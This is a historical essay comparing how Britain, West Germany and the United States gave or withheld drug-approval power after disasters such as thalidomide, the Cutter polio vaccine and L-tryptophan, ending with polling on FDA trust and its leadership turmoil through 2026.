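The veto formally went to ministers, and the experts kept an advisory role. But ministers could not refuse a drug on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy without first consulting the appropriate expert committee. If the committee was inclined to advise refusal, the company could put its case to the committee and, if that failed, to a new Medicines Commission, whose first chairman was Dunlop. The Committee on Safety of Medicines replaced the old committee on September 1, 1971, when licensing started.

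New submissions then fell from about 69 a month in the first eight months of 1971 to about 37 a month in the last four. Companies may have hurried to submit drugs before the change. The new procedure may also explain much of the fall, since staff could grant clear cases themselves and had to refer only doubtful ones to the committee.

### Practolol

In 1970 the British company ICI began selling practolol, a heart drug that had gone through the voluntary scheme. In November of that year *The Spectator* wrote that the scheme had not made "a single important boob". But practolol damaged patients' eyes and skin, and in some people it caused scar tissue around the bowel. Some patients went blind and some died. Doctors published reports of the damage in 1974 and 1975, and ICI then withdrew the drug from general use. The yellow cards had given little warning, because few doctors connected a patient's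 sore eyes with a heart medicine until they read about other cases.

The sociologists John Abraham and Courtney Davis studied the case in *Testing Times* (2006) and described it as "reluctant regulation". The phrase also fits the earlier history, when Cohen's sub-committee trusted manufacturers' testing and ministers delayed legislation. By the time the harm became known, the regulators had held legal powers for more than three years, so the lack of a statute cannot explain all the reluctance.

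The voluntary scheme does not deserve all the blame, because practolol's worst effects took a long time to appear and a compulsory system might have cleared the drug on the same evidence. But the case weakens the claim that Dunlop's committee had proved itself by 1970. Much of the committee's reputation rested on the absence of a known failure, and practolol was already on sale, with its worst effects not yet recognised.

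### Whether the committee earned its statutory role

The case that it did rests mainly on Robinson's speech. He said that the committee's four years of work had been "invaluable", and that a bill introduced without this experience would have been worse. The committee had also asked for legislation, writing in its annual report for 1965 that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it but that the arrangements should become permanent by law.

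Robinson had good reason to be generous, since the bill needed the support of doctors and drug companies who liked the existing scheme. He had wanted a statute before the committee existed. *The Spectator*, which opposed the change, recalled that he had attacked the voluntary system when it was first proposed, saying it would not work and no Labour government would agree to it. In the same 1968 speech, Robinson said that legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years", which puts its origin before anyone knew that thalidomide harmed unborn children.

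A statute of some kind was therefore already likely in April 1963, nine months before the committee looked at its first drug. The government was reviewing the law, two of its own advisers had asked for legislation, and the opposition was committed to it. The disaster had made an old plan urgent. Dunlop's committee may even have delayed the law, because a voluntary scheme that seems to work makes a compulsory one look unnecessary. Some people still thought it unnecessary long afterward, and Hartley and Maynard (1982), in a study of the costs and benefits of regulating medicines, even discussed returning to the voluntary approach.

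The committee did earn influence over the form of the law. Robinson promised to preserve the flexibility and professional responsibility that the committee had asked for, and the Act guaranteed outside experts a part in every refusal. If the committee had failed publicly before 1968, Parliament would probably still have passed a medicines act, but one that relied more on civil servants and less on professors.

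### West Germany's 1961 law

West Germany passed its first general drug law in May 1961, six months before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, which it sold as Contergan. Ministry officials had completed a first draft in 1956, and the government had sent a bill to parliament in 1958. Kirk's extensive archival study of the affair refutes the common assumption, based on the closeness of the dates, that the disaster produced the law. The law is an example of drug legislation without a disaster behind it, and it was correspondingly mild.

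The West German law required drug manufacturers to have permits and companies to register branded medicines with the Federal Health Office. When a company registered a medicine, the office checked that the paperwork was complete but did not judge whether the drug was safe or whether it worked. The law banned harmful drugs, but the government later conceded that the ban's wording could be read as demanding full scientific proof that a drug had caused the harm, which was hardly ever possible.

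This light regulation reflected wide agreement about who should control medicines. Stoff, reviewing Niklas Lenhard-Schramm's history of West German drug regulation, reports that until 1961 the public regarded drug control as a matter of self-regulation by the industry, doctors and pharmacists, all of whom enjoyed high standing. Legislators trusted these groups too. They did not object to regulating products in general, as Germany had had a food law since 1879.

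That trust proved harmful in the case of thalidomide. *The History of Thalidomide* describes how Grünenthal launched the drug as a "non-toxic" sedative after limited laboratory work and clinical trials, none of them double-blind (where neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug). Kirk finds that the authorities and the professional journals responded too timidly to signs of trouble.

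### From registration to approval, 1964 to 1978

The disaster ended the agreement on self-regulation, but nothing quickly replaced it. A 1964 amendment required companies registering a new substance to submit reports of their tests and declare that they had tested it properly. A 1971 federal guideline described how to test drugs, but the Federal Health Office still had no general power to refuse a drug on the grounds of poor evidence.

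The government presented its replacement, a bill to reorganize drug law, in January 1975 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts*, 1975). Companies would have to prove a drug's quality, efficacy and safety with laboratory, animal and clinical studies before the office approved it. The explanatory text gives two main reasons for the change.

The government said it had drawn the necessary conclusions from the criminal trial of Grünenthal employees in Aachen, which ended without a verdict in December 1970 after the company agreed to pay compensation. A later Bundestag paper cites the court's order ending the trial, which stated that a company must withdraw a drug at once if doubts arise about whether it causes malformations, even without final proof. The bill similarly banned the sale of any drug that there was good scientific reason to suspect of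 causing unacceptable harm. It also proposed a fund, paid for by the industry, for patients injured by drugs when nobody was provably at fault.

The other reason was a European Economic Community directive of January 1965, which required member states to approve medicines before sale. The bill's drafters described the change to approval as an obligation under the Treaties of Rome. The directive was partly a response to thalidomide, so the disaster still had an effect, but through European law and ten years late. Britain was not yet a member when it passed the Medicines Act, so the directive did not bind it.

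The new law passed in 1976 and took effect in 1978. In its *History*, BfArM, Germany's present drug agency, calls the thalidomide disaster "pivotal" for the introduction of licensing. That is a fair description of the cause, but it doesn't explain the sixteen-year delay.

One reason is that the state had little expertise of its own. The Federal Health Office founded its drug institute only in 1975. The government calculated that the new law would require 216 staff, but the office had 78. The office would therefore get most of the staff it needed to judge drugs only when it gained the power to refuse them, or later.

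The hormone product Duogynon shows how little the office did in the meantime. The Berlin company Schering sold it as a pregnancy test, and doctors first suspected in late 1961 that it might harm the fetus. The parliamentary paper reports that the product lost its approval as a pregnancy test in Britain in 1970, when Dunlop's committee was still voluntary. In West Germany, Schering gave up that use in stages between 1972 and 1978, after warnings from a drug bulletin and the medical profession's own drug commission. One drug is weak evidence, but it suggests that a voluntary committee that reviewed the evidence could do more than a legal register kept without such a review.

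### What the comparison can show

The experience of the three countries contradicts a simple version of the disaster explanation, in which more victims bring faster or stronger regulation. Disasters may still matter, since in each country compulsory approval in its current form came after thalidomide, and officials cited the drug when arguing for it.

The number of victims also depended partly on the regulation each country already had. Kirk credits the American escape to stricter law, a central agency and a careful reviewer. *The Spectator* argued instead that no control system of the time would have stopped thalidomide, because nobody was thinking about damage to the fetus. That is too pessimistic, because Kelsey held the drug back over other defects in the evidence until the news arrived from Germany. But if a strong regulator both limits the number of victims and makes the next law easier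 to pass, small disasters will tend to go with fast legislation even if alarm does help laws pass. Congress was adding to a veto that had existed since 1938, while Britain and West Germany had to create one.

Other differences could explain the delays without any reference to reputation:

- Parliament. An American senator could hold hearings and push a bill against the wishes of the administration. In Britain the timetable depended largely on ministers, and Powell preferred to wait. West Germany's bill also needed the consent of the upper house, which represents the states.
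- Industry and the medical profession. British companies and doctors supported a voluntary committee before it existed, which gave ministers an easy alternative to a law. In West Germany they were themselves the accepted regulators.
- Litigation. While British families were suing Distillers, the law on contempt of court discouraged newspapers from discussing who was to blame, and the Sunday Times began its famous campaign for the victims only in 1972. In West Germany the courts had the opposite effect, because a long public trial kept the subject alive and influenced the eventual law.

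The reputation explanation fits the first years after the disaster well. Americans had a public agency that had just been proved right, so Congress gave it more power. The British trusted senior doctors, and ministers put them in charge. West Germans had trusted private institutions, and the state moved slowly to take over from them.

The reputation account is weaker for West Germany in 1976. The Federal Health Office had reacted timidly to thalidomide, was short of scientists, and was a main target of public criticism over Duogynon. It had not earned a reputation like the FDA's, but it still received a veto over new drugs, because European law required somebody to hold one and the office already kept the register.

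## Disasters that did not strengthen the existing gatekeeper

Thalidomide eventually brought compulsory approval to Britain and West Germany and tightened it in the United States. Two other American disasters ended differently. In 1955 a licensed polio vaccine paralyzed more than 150 people. The laboratory that had cleared it grew larger, and the FDA did not absorb it until 1972. In 1989 a dietary supplement caused an outbreak that killed at least 37 people, and five years later Congress passed a law that kept supplements exempt from premarket approval. The supplement case is a counterexample to the claim that a disaster is enough to produce gatekeeping power. The vaccine case is more complicated, because the regulator already had the power and had used it badly.

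### How live virus got into a licensed vaccine

In 1955 the Public Health Service, not the FDA, regulated vaccines, under a 1902 law passed after a disaster in St. Louis. The FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) recounts that thirteen children there died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin from the blood of an infected horse. The law required makers of vaccines and serums to admit inspectors and to hold a license, which the government could suspend or revoke. By the 1950s the Laboratory of Biologics Control, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran this system and decided whether each batch, or lot, could go on sale. Vaccine makers therefore faced a stricter gatekeeper than most drug companies, which could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

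Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by inactivating the virus with formaldehyde so that it could produce immunity without causing disease. They had to use enough formaldehyde to leave no live virus, but not so much that the vaccine became useless. The government based its standards largely on Salk's experience in his own laboratory and assumed that the process itself left a wide margin of safety. Tests for live virus were a backup, and a weak one if the sample was small. If a batch contained one live particle per liter, a perfect test on 50 milliliters would still miss it about 95 times in 100.

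The laboratory had reason to doubt the process. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six experimental lots failed the laboratory's safety tests in March 1954, and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. The committee running the coming field trial postponed it by four weeks. The trial had safeguards that ordinary vaccines lacked. The manufacturer, Salk and the government each tested the vaccine before any child received it. The sponsor, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, used vaccine from only two of the five producers to limit variation.

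Commercial production dropped these safeguards. On April 12, 1955, the trial's evaluators reported success, and the government licensed six manufacturers and began clearing lots within days. For most lots, it relied on the company's written record of production and testing. Before release, the laboratory finished its own tissue culture tests, the more sensitive kind, on only about half of the lots and its monkey tests on six lots.

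The written records covered only the lots that a company wanted to sell and left out the ones it had thrown away. Reviewers therefore could not see that live virus was turning up fairly often after the process should have killed it all. The laboratory knew from 1954 that inactivation could fail, but not how often, mainly because it had not asked. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the episode, spreads the blame more widely, including to manufacturers who did not fully understand the inactivation process.

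### The number of victims

On April 25 and 26, health officials in Chicago and California reported polio in six children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley. Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27 at the government's request. About 400,000 people had already received it. On May 7 the Surgeon General suspended the whole vaccination program.

The government's new polio surveillance unit made the fullest early count. In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall found that most of the victims had never received the vaccine and had apparently caught the virus from a vaccinated person.

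| | Cases | Paralytic cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their family members | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

Two lots, given to about 44,000 people, accounted for 67 of the cases. In about two-thirds of the paralyzed vaccine recipients, the paralysis began in the injected limb, much as it did in monkeys injected with live virus. The FDA's later history gives a higher total of more than 260 cases. Langmuir and his colleagues called their figures preliminary and accepted only cases that met fixed criteria, so they probably undercounted.

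### A larger laboratory with the same legal powers

The Public Health Service investigated its own failure, much as the Department of Agriculture had written the official account of the elixir deaths. It was fairly candid, and TIME reported that summer that it had found "fundamental weaknesses" in its safety tests. But in its June report the Service also presented the trouble as a side effect of rapid progress, since the vaccine had gone from experiment to mass production with unprecedented speed. By that explanation, the remedy was more science, which the same organization could supply.

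The Surgeon General turned the laboratory into a separate unit of NIH, the Division of Biologics Standards, with more staff and better facilities. Its scientists would visit factories during production. Manufacturers had to do more testing at two critical points in the process. The minimum requirements for the vaccine, previously only guides, were to become binding regulations. A committee of outside experts, including Salk, would recommend which lots to release. Releases resumed on May 13.

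In the short run, the failure strengthened the gatekeeper as an organization but gave it very little new legal power. The Public Health Service promised to review the 1902 law, yet in 1972 the licensing statute still required only safety, purity and potency.

Under the disaster explanation, a regulator that shares the blame for a disaster may lose power, but NIH's vaccine regulator did not in 1955. Part of the reason is probably that it already had a veto, so the obvious remedy was to use the veto better. It also had no strong rival. The FDA was so small that a citizens' committee was recommending that it triple its staff, and NIH had the virologists. Demand for the vaccine was also enormous, and moving the regulator to another agency could have delayed the program further.

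### Why the FDA took over vaccines in 1972

The division's next serious trouble was over efficacy. After the 1962 drug amendments, the FDA could refuse drugs that did not work, but the division believed it had no such authority over vaccines. Lawyers at its parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, disagreed, saying vaccines were legally drugs and the Secretary could delegate the power to NIH.

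The division's director, Roderick Murray, explained part of his resistance in a July 1969 memorandum that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later quoted. He wrote of a "continuing undercurrent" of proposals to merge the division with the FDA, and feared that asking for powers under the FDA's statute would give supporters of a merger another chance to press for it. The division wanted the power and had been asking for new legislation since 1964, but it was willing to go without rather than risk its independence. This counts against the view that officials always try to enlarge their authority.

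The delay left poor products on sale. In *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, a 1972 report for Senator Abraham Ribicoff, GAO said that most of the medical profession did not consider 75 of the 263 licensed products effective. One vaccine was supposed to treat eye infections by giving the patient a fever, which could reach 104 degrees.

The influenza findings were worse, because here the division had clear authority and did not use it. Of the 221 lots it released between 1966 and 1968, 130 fell below its own potency standards. One lot scored 0.8, 15 and 12 percent of the required strength on its three strains in the division's tests, but the division released it because the manufacturer had reported passing scores. In July 1968 the laboratory chief warned Murray against letting companies "make and sell poor influenza vaccines for another season". The division told GAO that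 its tests only checked whether manufacturers could test reliably. The mouse test then in use was erratic, which partly excuses the division, but when the chief retested 55 weak lots with a better method, 48 still failed.

TIME called the report "damning". In February 1972 the department delegated the efficacy power to NIH. That could have ended the matter, but later that year the department moved the division to the FDA and renamed it the Bureau of Biologics.

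The evidence suggests that these later troubles, not Cutter, caused the transfer. The transfer came seventeen years after the polio cases, and the complaints were about useless and weak vaccines rather than infectious ones. In a 1978 letter from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Ribicoff and two other senators attributed the change to the Senate's investigation and the GAO report. They had an interest in taking the credit, but the sequence of events supports their account.

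Cutter may still have contributed indirectly. In 1955 the Public Health Service decided to put little emphasis on repeating companies' tests. This was a reasonable approach to vaccine safety, since checks during production can catch problems that a final test misses. In the 1960s the same attitude let the division disregard its own bad results on influenza vaccine.

The transfer of vaccine regulation to the FDA is fairly good evidence for the reputation explanation of who receives power. Two public bodies could have held this power, and it went to the FDA, which had enjoyed high standing since thalidomide, rather than to the one with a record of lax enforcement. But the FDA's statute already covered vaccines as drugs, so an administrator who simply wanted consistent jurisdiction might have made the same choice. In either case, the transfer resulted from the work of auditors and a Senate subcommittee,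 without a new mass poisoning.

After the transfer, the FDA reviewed the safety, efficacy and labeling of every licensed product, though the new bureau's director, Harry Meyer, came from the old division. By 1978 the senators were reporting serious new doubts about the bureau, and the swine flu vaccination program had damaged public confidence. The FDA's good reputation had not solved two of the bureau's problems. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) found that a weak scientific base and the large number of products still limited the bureau's work.

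### The L-tryptophan outbreak

L-tryptophan is an amino acid, and people get about a gram of it a day from ordinary food. In the 1980s Americans also bought it in capsules, often to help them sleep. In the autumn of 1989, doctors in New Mexico noticed patients with disabling muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The illness became known as eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) alerted every state health department on November 9, according to its *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome Associated with Ingestion of L-Tryptophan*.

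The FDA acted quickly, asking companies on November 17 to recall supplements that supplied 100 milligrams or more of L-tryptophan a day. It knew of 287 illnesses and four deaths at the time. The following March it extended the recall to supplements with any dose, apart from products such as infant formula that need small amounts of L-tryptophan. Pink Sheet's *L-tryptophan recall* reported 1,411 illnesses and 19 deaths by then. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) counted 1,531 cases and 27 deaths by July 10, 1990. The FDA later reported more than 1,500 cases and at least 37 deaths, and said the true number of cases was probably much higher.

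The outbreak killed fewer people than the 105 whose deaths are usually attributed to Elixir Sulfanilamide, but it harmed far more Americans than thalidomide is known to have harmed. Based on the number of American victims alone, Congress had more reason to act in 1990 than in 1962.

The cause was less clear than in either earlier case. Some studies traced more than 95 percent of the illnesses to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, and investigators found several impurities in the suspect L-tryptophan, which suggested contamination. The FDA was not convinced that contamination explained everything, because many people took Showa Denko's product without falling ill, some people fell ill before or after the epidemic, and rats given L-tryptophan without the main suspected impurity also developed tissue damage.

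The cause of the outbreak mattered politically because a danger in L-tryptophan itself would support checking supplements before sale, while a bad product from one factory would support better manufacturing. Tyson & Associates leaned toward the manufacturing view in a report to Representative Henry Waxman after a health subcommittee hearing on supplements. According to the Pink Sheet, the firm argued that amino acids had a good safety record apart from the 1989 epidemic. The firm accepted an approval process for changes in how companies made L-tryptophan, and asked that makers of safe versions be allowed to keep selling them.

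### The 1994 supplement law

After the outbreak, the FDA looked for ways to control supplements more closely. According to the Pink Sheet's *L-Tryptophan, Other Dietary Supplements Will Be Spotlighted by FDA*, an official told a congressional subcommittee that a task force studied amino acids, vitamins and minerals, and other supplements as separate groups. David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, was troubled by the deaths and by the growing number of unproven health claims. He ordered raids and had the agency confiscate supplements that it considered unsafe or that companies sold for unapproved uses, according to the magazine *The Rheumatologist*.

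Manufacturers and users organized against this. Health-food stores urged customers to write to Congress, and many did. The FDA's own raids gave the campaigners their best material, and a television advertisement showed armed agents bursting into the actor Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, home to many supplement companies, was a strong ally. The FDA had built support in the 1930s with an exhibit of harmful products, but this time its opponents had the more memorable image.

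The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 was largely what the campaigners wanted. It defined dietary ingredients to include amino acids, such as L-tryptophan. Companies could generally sell supplements without getting FDA approval or sending the agency evidence of safety. For ingredients new to the market, they usually had to give the FDA 75 days' notice and explain why they expected the product to be safe, but they did not need the agency's consent. The FDA could also no longer argue, as it had against some products, that their ingredients were food additives and so required approval before sale.

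The law makes supplement companies responsible for selling safe products, as the FDA stressed in 2001. But if the agency asks a court to remove a supplement as unsafe, the government must prove every element of its case. Drugs were in a similar position before 1938.

The FDA kept some control over L-tryptophan. An import alert still restricted shipments in 2001, although the agency acknowledged that a company with evidence of safety could legally sell the supplement. The product has since returned in quantity. *Detection of impurities in dietary supplements containing l-tryptophan*, a study connected with an association that promotes amino acid research, cites a government database listing more than 800 supplements that contain it.

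### What organized opposition can outweigh

The L-tryptophan case had both supposed causes of gatekeeping power to some degree: a deadly event and a capable, well-known agency that had responded within days and wanted tighter control. The result was a law that limited the agency. A disaster and a reputable regulator together therefore do not always produce gatekeeping power, and may do so only when nobody with enough political strength objects.

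A defender of the reputation explanation could correctly reply that the FDA's standing was lower by 1994 than after thalidomide. But Congress had already sided with vitamin users in 1976, when it restricted the FDA's power to limit the strength of vitamins. The defender could also argue that reputation differs by audience and that supplement users had long distrusted the agency. This is plausible and fits Carpenter's theory, but it needs evidence from before the campaign. If the only evidence of a bad reputation is that the FDA lost, the explanation is circular again.

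The Cutter incident supports a narrower conclusion, that a disaster can discredit the body that was supposed to prevent it without removing that body from its role. The Public Health Service had to admit that its tests were inadequate, but it kept its role while it could present the failure as a scientific problem and had no obvious replacement.

### Whether these cases resemble prescription drugs

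The Cutter incident is close enough to other drug disasters to count, because vaccines are legally drugs and their makers needed a license before selling them. The main difference is that regulators already had a veto, so the incident can show only what happens to a gatekeeper that fails, not whether a disaster would have created that veto.

Supplements are a harder case because people choose them without a doctor and often regard access to them as a personal freedom. The same was true of many medicines in the 1930s, when manufacturers opposed the FDA's bill by defending people's right to treat themselves. The two cases differed more in who stood to lose than in the products themselves. The 1938 clause exempted remedies already on the market, so their makers had little reason to fight it, whereas premarket approval for supplements would have threatened products that millions of people were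 already taking.

The right remedy also depends on the kind of failure. A simple animal test would have caught the elixir before sale, but Cutter's vaccine went wrong in production, and L-tryptophan probably did too. A company could have tested L-tryptophan thoroughly in 1985 and still sold a contaminated batch in 1989. The natural remedy in both cases was control over factories, and the government got some of it. The 1955 reforms tightened production, and the 1994 Act let the FDA set manufacturing rules for supplements. The disaster explanation therefore explains the content of these reforms a little better than it explains gatekeeping power.

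## What happened to the FDA's power as its reputation fell

If reputation sustains gatekeeping power, an agency whose reputation falls should lose power. The FDA has been a test case since the early 2000s. Americans rate it much lower than they did, yet companies still need its approval to sell a new drug. The clearest change is in who inside the government controls that approval.

### Trust in the FDA since 2000

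The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006, according to the Asterisk review of Carpenter's book. The 2006 figure comes from the polling firm Harris Interactive, which surveyed 2,371 adults that May, according to The Pharma Letter. Harris asked about new prescription drugs and had people answer "based on what you know or have heard".

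The first figure, 61 percent, is less certain. Pharma Manufacturing's *Rating the FDA* gives 56 percent for the same question in 2004, which makes the drop 20 points in two years. The 61 percent may come from a broader question about the agency's overall work, which Harris had asked since 2000. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA still scored 57 percent on that broader question in a later poll.

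Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx between the 2004 and 2006 polls, after the FDA had been slow to act on evidence that the drug caused heart attacks and strokes. By 2009 the rating for new drugs had partly recovered, to 47 percent, according to figures in PharmTech.

The best guide to the FDA's reputation in later years is a question in Gallup (2023): "Would you say it is doing an excellent, good, only fair, or poor job?" The FDA's score stayed around 45 percent for most of the 2010s and fell during the pandemic. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that it then dropped seven points in a single year. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) puts it at 25 percent for September 1–17, 2026, the lowest on record. The two-point fall since 2025 is within the margin of error.

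People rate the FDA more favorably when pollsters ask about its information. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether people were confident that the agency was "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health". A majority still said yes, but the share who were very confident had fallen from 23 to 11 percent in two years.

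| Pollster and question | Share giving a positive answer |
|---|---|
| Harris: job done on the safety and efficacy of new drugs | 56% (2004), 36% (2006), 45% (2007), 47% (2009) |
| Gallup: job done overall | 38% (2009), 45% (2013), 46% (2017), 44% (2019), 40% (2021), 36% (2022), 38% (2023), 27% (2025), 25% (2026) |
| Annenberg: confidence in the FDA's public health information | 73% (September 2024), 59% (August 2026) |

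### New powers after the first fall

Congress responded to the decline in the FDA's reputation from 2004 to 2006 by giving the agency more authority. Senator Mike Enzi, who chaired the Senate HELP Committee, said in 2006 that recent concerns had caused the public to "lose confidence in our drug safety system". In 2007 the Senate passed a bill to set up a computer network that would search insurance and pharmacy records for signs of harm, and to raise fines for companies that refused to revise labels or do further studies. A version became law that September. These measures concerned drugs already on sale, where the FDA had always been weakest.

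The reputation explanation does not easily account for this. The disaster explanation does better, since the new rules targeted the kind of harm that had just occurred. Public opinion was also less hostile than the ratings suggest. In an early 2005 poll reported by BioWorld, only 14 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the FDA, but the pollsters said that an overwhelming majority wanted to maintain or increase its oversight. Many people apparently thought the agency was doing badly and should be stronger.

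Carpenter could reply that the FDA's wider reputation had survived, and that Congress was repairing an agency it still respected. In January 2007, eight months after the 36 percent result, another Harris poll placed the FDA among the six highest-rated of 13 federal agencies, according to the CDC (2007), which ranked first in that poll.

The criticism may even have made the FDA stricter. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted anecdotal reports from companies of new drug applications moving more slowly and meeting more difficulty, supposedly because officials were responding to their critics. Asterisk says that the agency's headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, largely because of fees from drug companies, and that it became the world's fastest reviewer of drugs. The FDA's legal authority and staff both expanded after the first collapse in its ratings, although Carpenter wrote in his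 2010 book that its power over medicines had "waned appreciably".

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The second fall came with much more damage to the organization. In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had openly distrusted the FDA and its employees, became Secretary of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. By Asterisk's estimate, staff cuts removed 15 percent of the workforce. Many of the most experienced leaders left, and the agency's political leaders overruled staff decisions.

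FDA officials had overruled reviewers before. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug review center, approved Exondys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against her staff's judgment and on limited evidence that it worked. But the later cases involved officials closer to the White House. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, who had advised the White House in both of President Trump's terms, told FDA vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine a month later with restrictions and follow-up requirements that it had not imposed before, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026).

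Brenner also helped oversee the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which sped up approval of drugs the administration favored. Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers questioned whether the program met the FDA's own scientific and regulatory standards.

The agency has had no permanent commissioner since May 2026, when Marty Makary resigned after scientific disputes, firings and leaks about internal dysfunction. Vinay Prasad, who led its vaccines and biologics division, had resigned in March. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, temporarily replaced Makary. Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide, but withdrew her name in November as support among Senate Republicans seemed to waver.

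On November 30 Kennedy named Brenner acting commissioner. Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Acting heads can usually serve only 210 days, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so some analysts expect the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

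### Self-inflicted damage or general distrust

There are two common explanations for the loss of trust. One, which Asterisk attributes to a New York Times article, is that years of missteps undermined the agency and made its present crisis possible. The other, which the reviewer prefers, is that trust in institutions collapsed across society and the FDA was one of many affected.

The first explanation is more convincing for the mid-2000s. A general loss of faith in government should have hurt other agencies' ratings too, but 12 of 13 agencies got positive ratings in the January 2007 poll, according to Government Executive's *Americans Give Thumbs-Up to Key Agencies* (2007).

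Some research also suggested that the FDA had a real problem. Since 1992 drug companies had paid fees for decisions by set deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times in the review. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely to leave the market later, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*. Carpenter thought reviewers were hurrying to avoid criticism from investors and patient groups. If so, the FDA was protecting its reputation with one audience at the expense of another. FDA officials disputed the study's conclusion.

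Concern about political interference also predates Kennedy. In the 2006 Harris poll, large majorities in both parties thought politics influenced the FDA's decisions. That year 997 FDA scientists answered the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Survey*, and some described interference with scientific findings.

The pandemic years fit the second explanation better. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA lost only four points in Gallup's ratings, while the CDC lost 24, the CIA 19 and the Postal Service 17. An agency's own mistakes can hardly explain a fall shared by several unrelated agencies. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average trust in national institutions has stayed low since then, at below 30 percent for the fifth year in a row.

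A general loss of trust in medicine or government does not explain the FDA's decline in 2025 and 2026 well. Makary suggested that the FDA was losing trust along with doctors and hospitals, but Annenberg found that confidence in people's own healthcare providers barely moved, from 88 percent in September 2024 to 87 percent in August 2026, while confidence in the FDA fell 14 points. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that Americans viewed eight of 12 agencies more favorably than unfavorably, though the survey did not ask about the FDA.

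The most likely cause of the decline in trust is the people in charge. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 67 percent had confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies and 43 percent in the agencies' leaders. Party loyalty matters too, since Democrats' ratings of most agencies fell after Trump returned to office and Republicans' rose. But it is not completely clear when the decline began. NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says* describes a poll by the health research group KFF in which trust in the FDA's recommendations had already fallen from 65 to 53 percent between June 2023 and Kennedy's nomination, while Annenberg's figures were stable through September 2024.

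### Legal power and practical power

The Novavax case shows that the FDA's power to block a product depends little on its reputation. The company had to wait for the agency's decision and accept the new conditions, whatever it thought of the officials who imposed them.

Companies' voluntary deference is more fragile. According to Asterisk, the FDA now routinely meets with companies to settle what evidence it will expect, and a company may then spend years on a trial designed to produce that evidence. Companies can rely less on this arrangement if political leaders can overrule the reviewers who made it. Drug companies are among those worried about the agency's condition, which suggests they value a predictable gatekeeper. A program that speeds up favored drugs also gives them a reason to court politicians instead of satisfying reviewers.

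Courts now defer less to federal agencies in general. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The FDA would now find it harder to stretch a word like "safe" as it did in the 1940s and 1950s. But the ruling applies to every agency, so it is weak evidence about the FDA's reputation. In April 2025 the Court unanimously sided with the FDA in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a dispute over its refusal to let companies sell flavored e-cigarettes, which, like drugs, need approval before sale.

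Falling trust could weaken the FDA more where it depends on people believing it, as with warnings and advice about vaccines. In spring 2026, 53 percent of Americans trusted the FDA, while 66 percent trusted state health agencies and 70 percent trusted local ones (de Beaumont Foundation, 2026). Twice as many people would follow the American Medical Association as the CDC if the two disagreed about a vaccine's safety. The FDA could face the same problem if medical associations or states openly contradicted it, since it can keep a product off the market but cannot make doctors prescribe one.

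Foreign regulators' opinion of the FDA need not follow American polls. China began to rebuild its drug reviews in 2015 largely on the FDA's model, years after the Vioxx-era fall in American confidence. This shows that the FDA's influence on scientific methods was durable before 2025. A better test of its present standing would be whether foreign regulators now repeat reviews they would once have accepted from the FDA.

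### Gaining the veto and keeping it

The FDA has kept its statutory gatekeeping power even as its reputation has fallen. This counts against the idea that an agency must maintain its reputation to keep such power, but it doesn't show how the FDA got it. Congress needed a majority to create the veto and would need another to remove it, so the law can outlast the conditions that produced it, whether those were public alarm, trust in the agency or both.

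Organized interests may also help preserve the law. In 1994 supplement makers and their customers had a strong reason to fight premarket approval. Established drug companies have much less reason to oppose it, because they have built their research and regulatory departments around it, and new competitors must meet the same requirement.

Reputation seems to matter more for the independence of the officials who use the veto. In 2011, people were still surprised when a politician overruled the FDA on a contraceptive pill. By 2025, they were considerably less likely to expect politicians to leave such decisions to the agency. The FDA could still refuse a drug, but its reviewers were less sure that their scientific judgment would decide the matter.

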